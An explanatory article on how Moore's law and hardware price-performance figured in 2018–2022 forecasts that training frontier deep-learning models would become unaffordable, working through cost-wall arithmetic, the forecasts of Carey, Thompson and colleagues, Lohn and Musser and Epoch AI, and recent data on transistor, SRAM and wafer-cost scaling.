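# Moore's law and the forecasts that deep learning would become unaffordable

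## How a forecast of computing costs works, and where Moore's law enters it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch, and a chip does arithmetic by turning billions of them on and off. For decades the price of computation fell steeply as transistor counts doubled, and many people now use "Moore's law" loosely to mean the falling price.

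That price matters to deep learning, the method behind most current artificial intelligence, in which a neural network learns from very large collections of examples. Between 2018 and 2022, several analysts projected that training the leading models would soon cost more than any company or state could pay. They extrapolated very fast growth in the computation used for each new model, and they also expected that better hardware would no longer make computation much cheaper, because transistor scaling was slowing. Companies have since continued to train larger models and pay for them. Judging how much of the error came from the analysts' view of hardware requires understanding the arithmetic behind such a forecast, which Moore's law enters at only one point, and indirectly.

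### Training compute and its price

A neural network is essentially a long list of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce that error. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding numbers in a form of scientific notation. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, in operations per second.

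Because the totals are so large, researchers often count in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. *AI and Compute* (2022), a brief by Lohn and Musser for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, estimates that a standard laptop would need about a year to do that much work. The laptop would need several millennia to do the 3,640 petaFLOPS-days of work that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model.

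Developers train neural networks on accelerators, chips designed for one class of calculation, in this case matrix arithmetic. The main kinds are the GPU (graphics processing unit), originally designed for drawing images, and Google's TPU (tensor processing unit). Accelerators do these calculations quickly but give up speed on others. CSET's *AI Chips* explains that they perform many identical, independent operations at once, while a general-purpose processor performs them in sequence.

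The measure that matters to a buyer of accelerators is price-performance, the computing speed per dollar of hardware, expressed in FLOP/s per dollar and adjusted for inflation. It can improve even as chips become more expensive. The price of Nvidia's flagship chip rose from $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) to $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a primer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. But the H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar and, at six times the price, about a hundred times as much per chip.

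Speed per dollar is still not quite what a cost forecast needs. The buyer wants to know how many operations a dollar yields in all, and that depends also on how long the chip stays in service and on utilization, the share of its peak speed that a real training run achieves. Epoch AI puts the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model that developers trained on it at 3.9 years. It would be wrong, then, to charge the whole price of the hardware to one model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) charges each model with a portion of that price, plus energy. An analyst can instead take the hourly rent that cloud companies ask, which covers the building and the cooling as well. Either way the calculation is a division:

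training cost = training compute ÷ useful operations obtained per dollar

Lohn and Musser estimated the cost of training GPT-3 from the rental price of Google's chips. A TPU v3 running at its advertised top speed would take about 57 hours to perform one petaFLOPS-day of computation, at a cost of about $450. At that rate, a dollar buys about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ operations, and training GPT-3 costs about $1.65 million. But no real run keeps its chips at top speed throughout, and a run that averages half that speed costs twice as much. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was closer to the truth, but used the lower figure to avoid overstating the rise in costs.

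### What Moore and Dennard described

Gordon Moore made his prediction in a trade magazine when he was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chipmaker. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) based the prediction on the cost per component. Putting more components on one piece of silicon makes each one cheaper, because the price of the silicon and its package is spread over more of them. Past some number, however, defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that this cost was lowest at 50 components per chip in 1965. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

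In 1975 Moore slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, the version most people know. Chris Mack, a specialist in printing chips, describes the revision in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015) and writes that the law "is not one simple concept". According to Mack, it was at first about fitting more components onto each chip, and later about making each transistor smaller and cheaper, whether or not the chip held more of them.

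Smaller transistors also used to be faster and use less power, a pattern called Dennard scaling after Robert Dennard of IBM. The power a transistor draws is proportional to f × C × V², where f is how often it switches, C is its capacitance (the charge it has to move per volt), and V is the voltage. If engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage to 0.7 of their former values, the capacitance also falls to 0.7 and the transistor can switch 1/0.7 times as fast, so its power falls to 0.7², or about half. Its area also falls by about half, so twice as many transistors fit into the same space, each some 40 percent faster, and the chip runs no hotter.

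In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explain why this could not last. A transistor needs a minimum voltage to shut off properly, and that minimum does not shrink with the transistor. Below it, current leaks through transistors that are supposed to be off. From the early 2000s, chip voltages fell slowly, if at all.

### Four meanings of "the end of Moore's law"

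In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Moore's law was dead, and about a week later Intel said it was alive and well. Digital Trends' *Intel says Moore's Law is alive and well. Nvidia says it's dead* pointed out that Huang was making an economic point, while Intel was defending its plans for ever smaller transistors. Both could be right, because the "death" of Moore's law can refer to at least four different events.

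In one sense, which is how CSET uses the word, "slowing" means that transistor density takes longer to double. Even if doubling takes three years instead of two, a chip still holds about ten times as many transistors after a decade.

The cost per transistor can stop falling even while transistors keep shrinking. Chipmakers cut chips from discs of silicon called wafers, and a transistor's cost is the cost of the area it takes up. According to Mack's figures in IEEE Spectrum, the cost of a given area of finished silicon rose about 10 percent a year in the decade before 2015, while the area per transistor shrank by about 25 percent a year. Each transistor therefore still got about 17.5 percent cheaper a year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825). At that rate of shrinking, transistors would have stopped getting cheaper if the cost of silicon area had risen by a third or more each year. Hutcheson (2025), in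 *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, argues that the cost of wafer area is now rising faster than density. Hutcheson, an industry analyst who championed the law for forty years, calls it dead for that reason alone and expects scaling itself to continue.

The phrase can also refer to the end of Dennard scaling, after which new transistors may be smaller and more numerous without being much faster or drawing much less power. Designers can then add transistors to a chip but cannot run them all at full speed without overheating it.

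Finally, people use the phrase to mean that the cost per operation stops falling. Only this last event enters the identity for training cost directly. The others affect it by way of a second relation, which holds if one ignores electricity and the seller's profit:

operations per dollar = operations per transistor ÷ cost per transistor

Both quantities on the right are totals over the chip's working life. If transistors stop getting cheaper, operations per dollar can still rise if designers get more operations out of each transistor. In January 2026 Huang presented Nvidia's Rubin chips as delivering five times the AI computing of their predecessors with only 1.6 times the transistors, according to RTÉ's *Nvidia CEO Huang says next generation of chips in full production* (2026). That would be about three times as many operations per transistor. This is a manufacturer's figure that applies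 to answering users' requests, not to training, and depends on a special number format, so it proves little about training costs. It does illustrate that operations can grow much faster than transistor counts. Transistors might also get cheaper without any gain to the buyer, if sellers raise their margins.

Much of the confusion comes from using "Moore's law" in more than one of these senses within a single argument. When Huang defended the price of a new graphics card in 2022, he cited the much higher price of wafers, which affects the cost per transistor. Windows Central's *Nvidia CEO declares Moore's Law dead following high-priced RTX 4090 launch* reported his conclusion that buyers could no longer expect twice the performance for the same money every year and a half. In a March 2026 keynote, published as a transcript (Nvidia, 2026), Huang again said that Moore's law had run out of steam,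 but in the same passage he said that accelerators keep bringing the cost of computing down. These statements are consistent only if "Moore's law" there means that general-purpose chips get cheaper through better transistors. A forecaster who infers from stalled transistor progress that computing prices will stop falling needs separate evidence for that step.

### The time to a cost wall

For decades the cost of running neural networks stayed about level, because the networks grew in proportion to hardware performance and computing power per dollar rose about as fast as computing power per chip. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) cites one measure by which hardware improved roughly 50,000-fold over that time. Then, between 2012 and 2019, the compute used in leading systems grew about tenfold a year. Much of that growth came from running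 more chips for longer, which raised costs roughly in proportion to the chip-hours used.

To turn such a trend into a date, let K be the cost of the leading training run today and B the most that anyone would pay for one. Suppose that training compute doubles g times a year and price-performance h times a year, so that a doubling every two years is h = 0.5. Utilization and the working life of chips stay as they are. After t years compute has grown by a factor of 2^(gt), but each dollar yields 2^(ht) times as many operations. By the identity, the cost is then

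K × 2^(gt) ÷ 2^(ht) = K × 2^((g − h)t)

The cost wall is the moment at which this equals B. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives the time T until then:

T = log₂(B/K) ÷ (g − h)

The numerator is the number of times today's cost must double to reach the limit, and the denominator is the number of times the cost doubles each year. If h equals g, the cost stays level and never reaches the limit. If h is larger than g, each new leading model costs less than the last.

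Suppose the leading model costs $10 million to train and nobody will pay more than $10 billion. That limit is 1,000 times the current cost, or almost ten doublings. The years until the cost reaches the limit are as follows.

| Training compute doubles | Price-performance never improves (h = 0) | It doubles every four years (h = 0.25) | It doubles every two years (h = 0.5) | It doubles every year (h = 1) |
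|---|---|---|---|---|
| every three months (g = 4) | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| every six months (g = 2) | 5 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10 |
| every year (g = 1) | 10 | 13.3 | 20 | no wall |

A forecast depends less on the assumed rate of hardware improvement when the use of compute grows faster. If compute doubles every three months, a forecaster who assumes that hardware has stopped improving expects deep learning to become unaffordable in two and a half years. One who assumes that price-performance still doubles every two years expects it about four months later. If compute doubles only once a year, the same difference in assumptions moves the date by ten years.

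Lohn and Musser applied this comparison to OpenAI's 2018 finding that compute in the largest training runs had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012 (g of about 3.5). If the price of compute stayed flat, by June 2026 one training run would cost more than the US economy produces in a year. That date moved to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

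The date when costs reach the spending limit depends on the logarithm of that limit, so even a large error in the limit changes the date little when growth is fast. If g is 4 and h is 0.5, a limit ten times as high delays the date by about eleven months, but if g is 1 and h is still 0.5, the delay is more than six and a half years.

The formula treats the growth of compute as independent of its price, a weakness that remains whatever numbers are used. Buyers may train larger models when computation gets cheaper, and they will presumably slow down well before a bill reaches the most they could pay. Growth would then slow gradually instead of stopping abruptly at a spending limit.

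The growth rate of actual costs gives g − h without a separate estimate of either rate. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* finds that the cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a range of 2.0 to 2.9. That is about 1.3 doublings a year, far fewer than the 3.5 that OpenAI's trend would imply if prices were flat. At that measured rate, the thousandfold gap in the invented case would take about eight years to close. If compute had grown just as fast but price-performance had improved by half a doubling a year less, the gap would take under six years to close.

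## The forecasts and the hardware progress each assumed

Between 2018 and 2022, Ryan Carey, Thompson and colleagues, Lohn and Musser, and Epoch AI each worked out how far deep learning could go before it became too expensive. They used different methods and spending limits, but all were responding to a fact that OpenAI had made public in May 2018.

### The compute trend

In OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of some fifteen well-known results. They found that the largest totals had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. The trend runs from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that needed about 0.006 petaFLOPS-days, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and needed more than 300,000 times as much. A doubling every two years would have produced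 a sevenfold increase over the same period.

Where a paper described its network fully, Amodei and Hernandez counted the additions and multiplications for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed and the length of the run, usually assuming that the chips had reached a third of that speed. For AlexNet, the direct count gives 0.0054 petaFLOPS-days, and the estimate from two graphics chips running for five to six days gives 0.0058. They aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, which is good enough for a quantity that has grown 300,000-fold. They counted each addition or multiplication as one operation regardless of precision (the number of bits that store each number), which matters for the price data that Carey used.

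OpenAI attributes part of the growth to hardware that performs more operations for a given price, but most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Until 2014, most results came from one to eight GPUs. Over the next two years, large-scale results used 10 to 100.

Amodei and Hernandez wrote that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency, but they thought both limits were some way off. The hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars to buy, while the world was spending a trillion dollars a year on hardware. They warned against being confident that the trend would stop in the short term.

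### How long anyone could keep paying

Carey (2018) replied within two months, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 more years. The calculation depends on the cost of the largest training run at the time, the most anyone would spend on one, and how fast the cost was growing.

Carey roughly estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost $10 million, including preliminary runs. Demis Hassabis, the head of the company that built it, had said that the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other projects used it too. At Google's public rental prices, the final run alone would also have cost $35 million, and Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was about a tenth of that. Carey set the US government's spending limit at 1 percent of a year's GDP, or $200 billion, by analogy with the Manhattan Project. The limit for a private company was $20 billion, about what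 Amazon or Google then spent on all research and development in a year.

How fast the cost grows depends on how fast compute grows and how fast hardware prices fall. Carey used a compute doubling time of 3.5 months rather than 3.4 because OpenAI's post originally gave 3.5, as AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* records. Carey assumed that the price of an operation would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years.

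Both ends of that range come from AI Impacts, a research project that gathers data for forecasting AI. The fast end comes from *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), which found that computing power per dollar had grown by an average of about tenfold every four years over the previous quarter of a century. The slow end comes from *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (2017), which studied hardware prices from about 2011 to 2017. It found that performance per dollar was growing tenfold only every 10 to 16 years based on manufacturers' advertised peak speeds, and every 12 years based on results from Passmark, a website that collects benchmark scores. Progress was slow throughout the period but did not slow further.

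AI Impacts acknowledged that the benchmarks in these data conflicted, that many machines had no clear release price, and that any errors its researchers had missed would probably lean toward results they found believable. Carey also did not mention that the peak-speed figures are for single precision, in which each number takes up 32 bits, whereas OpenAI counted operations of any precision. If developers switched to shorter numbers that chips could process faster, the price of an operation in OpenAI's sense would fall faster than the single-precision figures indicated.

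Suppose compute grows by r factors of ten a year, and the price of an operation takes n years to fall tenfold. The cost of the leading run then grows by r − 1/n factors of ten a year, so the time it takes to rise tenfold is

1 ÷ (r − 1/n) years

If compute doubles every 3.5 months, it grows tenfold in 0.97 years, so r, the number of tenfold rises per year, is 1 ÷ 0.97, or 1.03. In a footnote, Carey mistakenly used 0.97 as r and so calculated that cost would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The correct figures are 1.05 years if hardware improves slowly and 1.28 years if it improves fast.

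A company's limit of $20 billion is 3.3 factors of ten above $10 million, and the government's limit is 4.3 above it. Multiplying through gives these times:

| Spending limit | Price of an operation falls tenfold every | Carey's result (years) | Corrected (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 12 years | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| $20 billion | 4 years | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| $200 billion | 12 years | 4.9 | 4.5 |
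| $200 billion | 4 years | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| $200 billion | 4 years, plus a further 1,000-fold fall | 10.2 | 9.3 |

The error made each estimate 7 to 9 percent too long, which does not change the conclusion. The corrected range, counted from July 2018, runs from about the start of 2022 to late 2027.

The last row is Carey's allowance for specialized hardware. Carey supposed that new chips might make computation 1,000 times cheaper on top of the usual improvement, and found that this would add only three to four years. The compute trend grows tenfold in about a year, so it would use up a thousandfold gain in about three. The headline figure of ten years already includes this gain, so adding more time for specialized chips would count it twice.

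Ordinary hardware progress matters even less. If prices fell tenfold every 4 years instead of every 12, the government would reach its limit only one year later. With no improvement at all, it would reach the limit after 4.2 years, only four months sooner than in the slow case. Uncertainty about the starting cost has a similarly sized effect. If AlphaGo Zero cost $3 million instead of $10 million, the limit would come about seven months later.

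Carey called the results upper bounds, since the trend could stop sooner if AI research proved less useful than people expected. Sustaining the trend for much more than a decade would require the economy to grow tenfold every year. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a congressional committee that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years on proven hardware. Carey thought that bold, because private companies would have dropped out by then. On the corrected figures, even the US government would be at about its limit.

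Carey forecast that the rapid growth of large models would end, not that the models would become unaffordable. He thought they might reach some important sizes first, including the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. A median estimate put this at about 7 million petaFLOPS-days, which the trend would pass within 3.5 years. After the trend ended, Carey expected the largest runs to keep growing slowly, driven again by Moore's law.

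### Accuracy targets at 2020 prices

Thompson and colleagues instead estimated what it would cost to reach a given accuracy on five standard tests, without giving dates. From published results, they fitted curves relating a model's error rate to the computation used to reach it, extended the curves to lower error rates, and converted the computation into dollars at the prices of the time. They used two kinds of curve because both fitted the data about equally well.

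| Test | Error rate in 2020 | Target | Cost in 2020 | Cost of target, cheaper curve | Cost of target, dearer curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (labeling photographs) | 11.5% | 5% | $10⁶ | $10¹¹ | $10¹⁹ |
| MS COCO (locating objects in pictures) | 46.7% | 30% | $10⁶ to $10⁷ | $10¹⁵ | $10²¹ |
| SQuAD 1.1 (answering questions on a text) | 4.6% | 2% | $10⁵ | $10⁷ | $10¹⁵ |
| CoNLL 2003 (finding names in a text) | 6.5% | 2% | $10⁵ | $10³⁵ | $10⁷⁴ |
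| WMT 2014 (English to French) | 54.4% | 30% | $10⁴ | $10¹⁵ | $10²² |

Halving the error on ImageNet would cost about a hundred billion dollars by the more favorable curve. Some of the other estimated costs exceed the output of the world economy by many orders of magnitude, while the SQuAD target would cost only about ten million dollars.

The hardware assumption is in the conversion from computation to dollars. Dividing each target's computation by its cost gives about 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in nearly every case, close to the rate that Lohn and Musser later derived from Google's rental prices. The price is therefore realistic for 2020, but using it for every target, however long the work would take, amounts to assuming that price-performance never improves.

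Thompson and colleagues gave reasons for not counting on hardware progress. By 2012 the move to GPUs had sped up neural networks more than 35-fold, but that was far less than the growth in compute that followed. They called the remaining gains from Moore's law meager. They expected diminishing returns from specialized chips, because these become efficient by giving up generality. Optical, analog and quantum machines might do better but had not yet displaced GPUs and TPUs. The argument is plausible, but it does not include a rate, so a reader cannot tell how much cheaper they thought computation would be in five or ten years.

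If price-performance doubled every two years, the $100 billion ImageNet run would cost about $3 billion in 2030. If the price of computation fell tenfold every 12 years, it would cost about $15 billion. Ordinary hardware progress would therefore move this target from the budget of a large state to that of a large company. It would make almost no difference to the more extreme figures. The two curves for ImageNet differ by a factor of 10⁸, which hardware would take 53 years to make up at one doubling every two years.

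Thompson and colleagues wrote that developers would not meet the computational requirements behind the targets, because the costs would be prohibitive and because so much effort was going into making the methods more efficient. They meant the figures to show how much more efficient deep learning would have to become. Reaching 5 percent error on ImageNet would take about a 100,000-fold improvement, from hardware, algorithms or anything else. Their data suggested that some of this might come from better algorithms. In one version of the analysis, three years of algorithmic progress was equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power, though they doubted that this held for the most advanced models.

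They still concluded that, on current trends, deep learning could not reach these targets, and that researchers would have to change the methods fundamentally or move to others. They were warning that progress through scaling was nearly over, not predicting that someone would soon face a hundred-billion-dollar bill for ImageNet.

### The trend against the US economy

Lohn and Musser revisited the compute trend, assuming that computing cost about $450 per petaFLOPS-day, the rate for Google's chips running at full speed. On that trend, a model at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. They compared the rising cost with that of some of the most expensive scientific projects in history.

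| What the largest training run would cost as much as | Amount | Date at constant prices |
|---|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a US laser fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo program, as a share of GDP | about $450 billion | October 2024 |
| A year of US GDP | all of it | June 2026 |

Nobody would spend a year of US GDP on one model, and Lohn and Musser thought it improbable that anyone would spend even what it cost to find the Higgs boson in the near term. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might already have broken.

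They had some evidence for constant prices. Amazon had not changed its GPU rental prices since 2017, nor Google since 2019, and Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 offered barely more 32-bit speed per dollar than its predecessor. But they did not rely on this evidence, since even if price-performance doubled every two years, the cost would pass GDP only eleven months later. In an endnote they tried a doubling every year, much faster than any rate they thought likely, and the cost still passed GDP before the end of the decade. The formula for the time to a cost wall gives a date of 2028 for that case.

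This test shows convincingly that if compute doubles every 3.4 months, no believable rate of hardware progress can sustain the trend for long. It cannot show that compute would keep doubling at that rate until money ran out, and there was already reason to doubt this. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaFLOPS-days in 2020, about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero had used in 2017. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the trend ended around the time OpenAI published it, with the compute of the largest runs doubling less than once between 2018 and 2021 instead of the expected ten or so times.

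Lohn and Musser wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, but also that GPT-3 fell short of the 20,000 petaFLOPS-days on the trendline for its release date. The shortfall is much larger if the trend starts from AlphaGo Zero's actual total in October 2017, because doubling every 3.4 months from there would have led to about a million petaFLOPS-days by the time GPT-3 appeared. The fitted line ran well below AlphaGo Zero. Changing the starting level by a factor of fifty shifts a forecast by 19 months, whereas assuming that compute per dollar doubles every two years, instead of staying constant, shifts it by 11.

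Lohn and Musser described two limits besides cost, one of which was the supply of chips. They estimated from sales figures that about 35 million accelerators a year went into data centers, and assumed that each lasted three years. They calculated that by the end of 2025, a single model on the trendline would need every accelerator in every data center for three years. They admitted that their estimate of the supply was crude and probably too high, but an error of a factor of ten would move the date by only a year. A shortage could also make computation more expensive, and GPUs were already selling at two to three times their list price.

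The remaining limit was communication between chips. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, so developers had to split them across several chips that passed results back and forth. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2021 language model with 530 billion parameters, took up 280 GPUs, and several copies ran at once on different parts of the training data. Lohn and Musser thought managing this communication was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, in which case cheaper chips would not have helped much.

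Lohn and Musser also made a more modest projection that did not depend on the trend. Using OpenAI's formulas for how much computation a language model of a given size needs, they estimated that a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost about $200 million. One with 100 trillion adjustable numbers would cost over $2 billion, which they considered very expensive but well within the means of a state. They expected compute to keep growing, but more slowly than the trend, which would soon consume the whole US economy.

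### A slower trend and three kinds of hardware progress

In 2022 Epoch AI repeated Carey's calculation with its own data on more than a hundred models. In these data, training compute had doubled about every six months since the start of deep learning, rather than every 3.4 months. Before that it had doubled about every 20 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. Epoch AI made three hardware-dependent estimates of when growth would return to the slower rate.

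| Scenario | Price of an operation falls tenfold every | Extra time from specialized hardware | Six-month doubling lasts another | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | very little | 8 years | 75% |
| Middle | 7 years | 3 years | 12 years | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 years | 18 years | 5% |

The weights are Epoch AI's best guesses, and they reflect a firm opinion that hardware would improve slowly. The weighted average of the three durations is a little over nine years, which would mean a change in about 2031.

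Hardware progress matters much more here than in the earlier forecasts. Without specialized hardware, the durations are 8, 9 and 12 years, a difference of four years between the slowest and fastest ordinary progress. In Carey's corrected calculation, the difference was one year. It is larger here because compute grows more slowly, doubling every six months, so falling prices cancel a larger share of the growth in cost. The spending gap is about the same in both forecasts. Epoch AI's durations imply a gap of a little over four orders of magnitude between the cost of a leading run and the limit, close to Carey's figure for the US government.

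The same calculation shows how large a gain from specialized chips each scenario allows for. The three extra years in the middle scenario correspond to a one-time gain of about 25-fold, and the six extra years in the bullish scenario to about 130-fold. Both are far below the 1,000-fold gain that Carey tried, but six years is more than that gain added in Carey's calculation, again because compute was growing more slowly than Carey had assumed.

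Epoch AI then simulated 10,000 possible paths. Each starts near the fast growth rate and drifts toward the slow one around a date drawn at random from the weighted scenarios. The median path reaches about 10²⁵·⁹ FLOP for the largest training run in 2025 and 10²⁸·⁷ in 2030. Growth slows because the scenarios impose a slowdown. Epoch AI did not forecast prices or budgets separately, so the simulation does not model a point at which developers refuse to pay for a larger run.

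Epoch AI insisted that these were projections and not predictions, partly because of Moore's law. Every path returns to slow growth at the historical rate, but Epoch AI thought Moore's law would probably break down in some important way over the next few decades. Compute would then take substantially longer than 20 months to double once budgets grew no faster than the economy, and the later part of the projection would be too high.

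### The part that Moore's law played

Only Thompson and colleagues based their case on hardware improvements running out. They argued that Moore's law would bring little further improvement and that specialization would not replace it, and they priced every target on that assumption. Their result depends on the assumption less than their argument suggests, because a 100,000-fold gain would take 33 years even if Moore's law continued at one doubling every two years.

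Carey treated Moore's law as the background rate that would continue whatever happened to the compute trend. The slow end of the hardware range describes a period of disappointing GPU prices, which Carey did not explain with any theory about transistors. Lohn and Musser mentioned the approaching end of Moore's law as a reason researchers had turned to running many chips in parallel, but they based their assumption of constant prices on rental lists and then showed that it made little difference. Epoch AI's projection assumes that Moore's law will continue for decades, although Epoch AI did not expect it to.

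The forecasts' agreement on hardware is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of them share a slow rate of progress that traces back to one small collection of GPU prices from 2011 to 2017. Lohn and Musser wrote that computation per dollar had doubled every 2.3 years since the 1940s and every three to five years in the past decade. They cited AI Impacts, which gave the same rates as tenfold increases every 7.7 years and every 10 to 16 years. Epoch AI's slow and fast scenarios are the two ends of Carey's range, and Epoch AI gave the slow scenario three quarters of the weight. If the price collection lacked something important about the chips that developers would use for training, the omission would affect all three forecasts.

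Expressed as doubling times, the assumed rates are as follows.

| Forecast | Training compute doubles every | Price-performance doubles every | Role of Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey (2018) | 3.5 months | 1.2 to 3.6 years; one case adds a 1,000-fold gain | Continues in the background |
| Thompson and colleagues (2020) | no rate; fitted curves set the amount | never | Its slowing is part of the argument |
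| Lohn and Musser (2022) | 3.4 months | never, 4 years or 2 years; 1 year in an endnote | Mentioned in passing |
| Epoch AI (2022) | about 6 months | 3.6 years (75%), 2.1 years (20%) or 1.2 years (5%) | Sets the growth rate after the slowdown |

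## What slowed in transistor scaling and what continued

In 2020, when Thompson and colleagues called the remaining gains from Moore's law meager, the best chip factories were still roughly on Moore's schedule. They fell behind soon afterwards, and some of the gains that used to come with smaller transistors almost stopped.

### What each new process node delivered

During the decades of Dennard scaling, transistors became smaller, faster and cheaper and used less power with each new process node (a generation of chip manufacturing, with a nominal size such as 5 nm). In *The End of Moore's Law, CPUs (as we know them)*, Hennessy (2019) credits these gains and better chip designs with making processors 1.4 times as fast each year for more than forty years.

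Gains in speed and power weakened first, in the early 2000s, when voltages stopped falling much. Gains in density and cost held up for about another fifteen years. The first four rows below are derived from estimates for the 16 nm to 3 nm nodes in *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*. The last row is for the 2 nm node of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. It comes from a TSMC conference paper quoted in Lapedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*.

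| Step | Transistors per area | Switching delay | Power | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 12 nm | ×1.2 | −20% | −22% | −14% |
| 12 to 7 nm | ×2.5 | −26% | −39% | −38% |
| 7 to 5 nm | ×1.8 | −31% | −30% | −16% |
| 5 to 3 nm | ×1.6 | −12% | no change | −4% |
| 3 to 2 nm | at least ×1.15 | 15% more speed at the same power | −30% at the same speed | disputed |

TSMC began volume production at 16 nm in 2015 and at 5 nm in 2020. Transistor density rose 5.3-fold between those nodes, doubling every 2.1 years. It rose only about 1.8-fold between 5 nm and 2 nm, which entered production at the end of 2025. At that pace, density takes more than six years to double. A designer who moves to 2 nm must also choose between the extra speed and the full power saving, whereas Dennard scaling provided both.

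People who watched Intel would have dated the slowdown earlier. In a 2019 lecture, Hennessy illustrated it with Intel's processors, which had fallen about tenfold behind Moore's schedule. But Intel was having trouble with its own manufacturing, and TSMC made Nvidia's data-center chips.

TSMC's plans suggest that progress will slow further. TSMC says its A14 node, due in 2028, will fit just over 20 percent more logic into a given area than its 2 nm node does. If each full node adds no more than that, density will take about a decade to double. The refinements between full nodes are smaller. TSMC (2026) expects a 2028 version of the 2 nm process to increase density by 2 to 3 percent, and A13, the 2029 successor to A14, to save 6 percent in area.

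### Memory stopped shrinking before logic

Chips keep the numbers they are working on in SRAM, a type of memory that uses the same transistors as the arithmetic circuits, usually six per bit. AI chips need a lot of SRAM. By Hennessy's figures, fetching data from a separate memory chip takes over a thousand times as much energy as multiplying two 16-bit numbers, and memory occupied 44 percent of Google's first TPU, more than the arithmetic units.

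SRAM practically stopped shrinking at 3 nm. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that an SRAM cell takes up 0.021 square micrometers on N3E, the main version of TSMC's 3 nm node, the same as on 5 nm. On the original 3 nm version, the cell was 5 percent smaller than that. WikiChip Fuse also estimated the size of a hypothetical chip with ten billion transistors, 40 percent of them in SRAM. Moving the chip from 16 nm to 5 nm would shrink it from 255 to 56 square millimeters, but moving it to 3 nm would shrink it only to 44, because the SRAM would still take up 12.6.

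Logic cells kept shrinking partly because designers gave each transistor fewer fins, the upright strips of silicon that carry its current. This method does not work for SRAM memory cells, according to TechInsights' *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?*, and they have lagged behind logic since 2018. Small random differences between transistors also matter more as SRAM cells shrink. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher*, an engineer at the design-software company Cadence said that the newest nodes improve SRAM density by less than 15 percent.

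TSMC fit about 10 percent more memory into the same area at 2 nm. *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, Tom's Hardware's preview of TSMC's paper, reported that the memory cell had shrunk to about 0.0175 square micrometers. Lapedus and IEEE Spectrum (2025), covering a later conference, both give 0.021, and Lapedus explains that TSMC saved the space in the circuits around the cells. If they are right, the densest memory cell has hardly shrunk since 2020.

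### Wafer prices and the cost of a transistor

Whether transistors are still getting cheaper depends largely on the price of a wafer, which TSMC does not publish. SemiMedia puts it at around $2,000 for 90 nm in 2004, $10,000 for 7 nm, $16,000 for 5 nm and nearly $20,000 for 3 nm. Part of the increase came from lithography. James explains in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* that the finest features at 3 nm require several exposures to extreme ultraviolet light, which made manufacturing more expensive. For N3E, TSMC went back to single exposures on some layers and gave up some density.

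SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that one version of TSMC's 3 nm circuit layout, called FinFlex 2-1, offered 56 percent more density than 5 nm at 35 percent higher cost. That would make each transistor about 13 percent cheaper (1.35 ÷ 1.56 = 0.87), which SemiAnalysis called the weakest improvement from a major process in over fifty years. *Defying Moore* gives a saving of only 4 percent. Its wafer prices and areas would imply 21 percent, so its cost estimate must include something else, such as defects.

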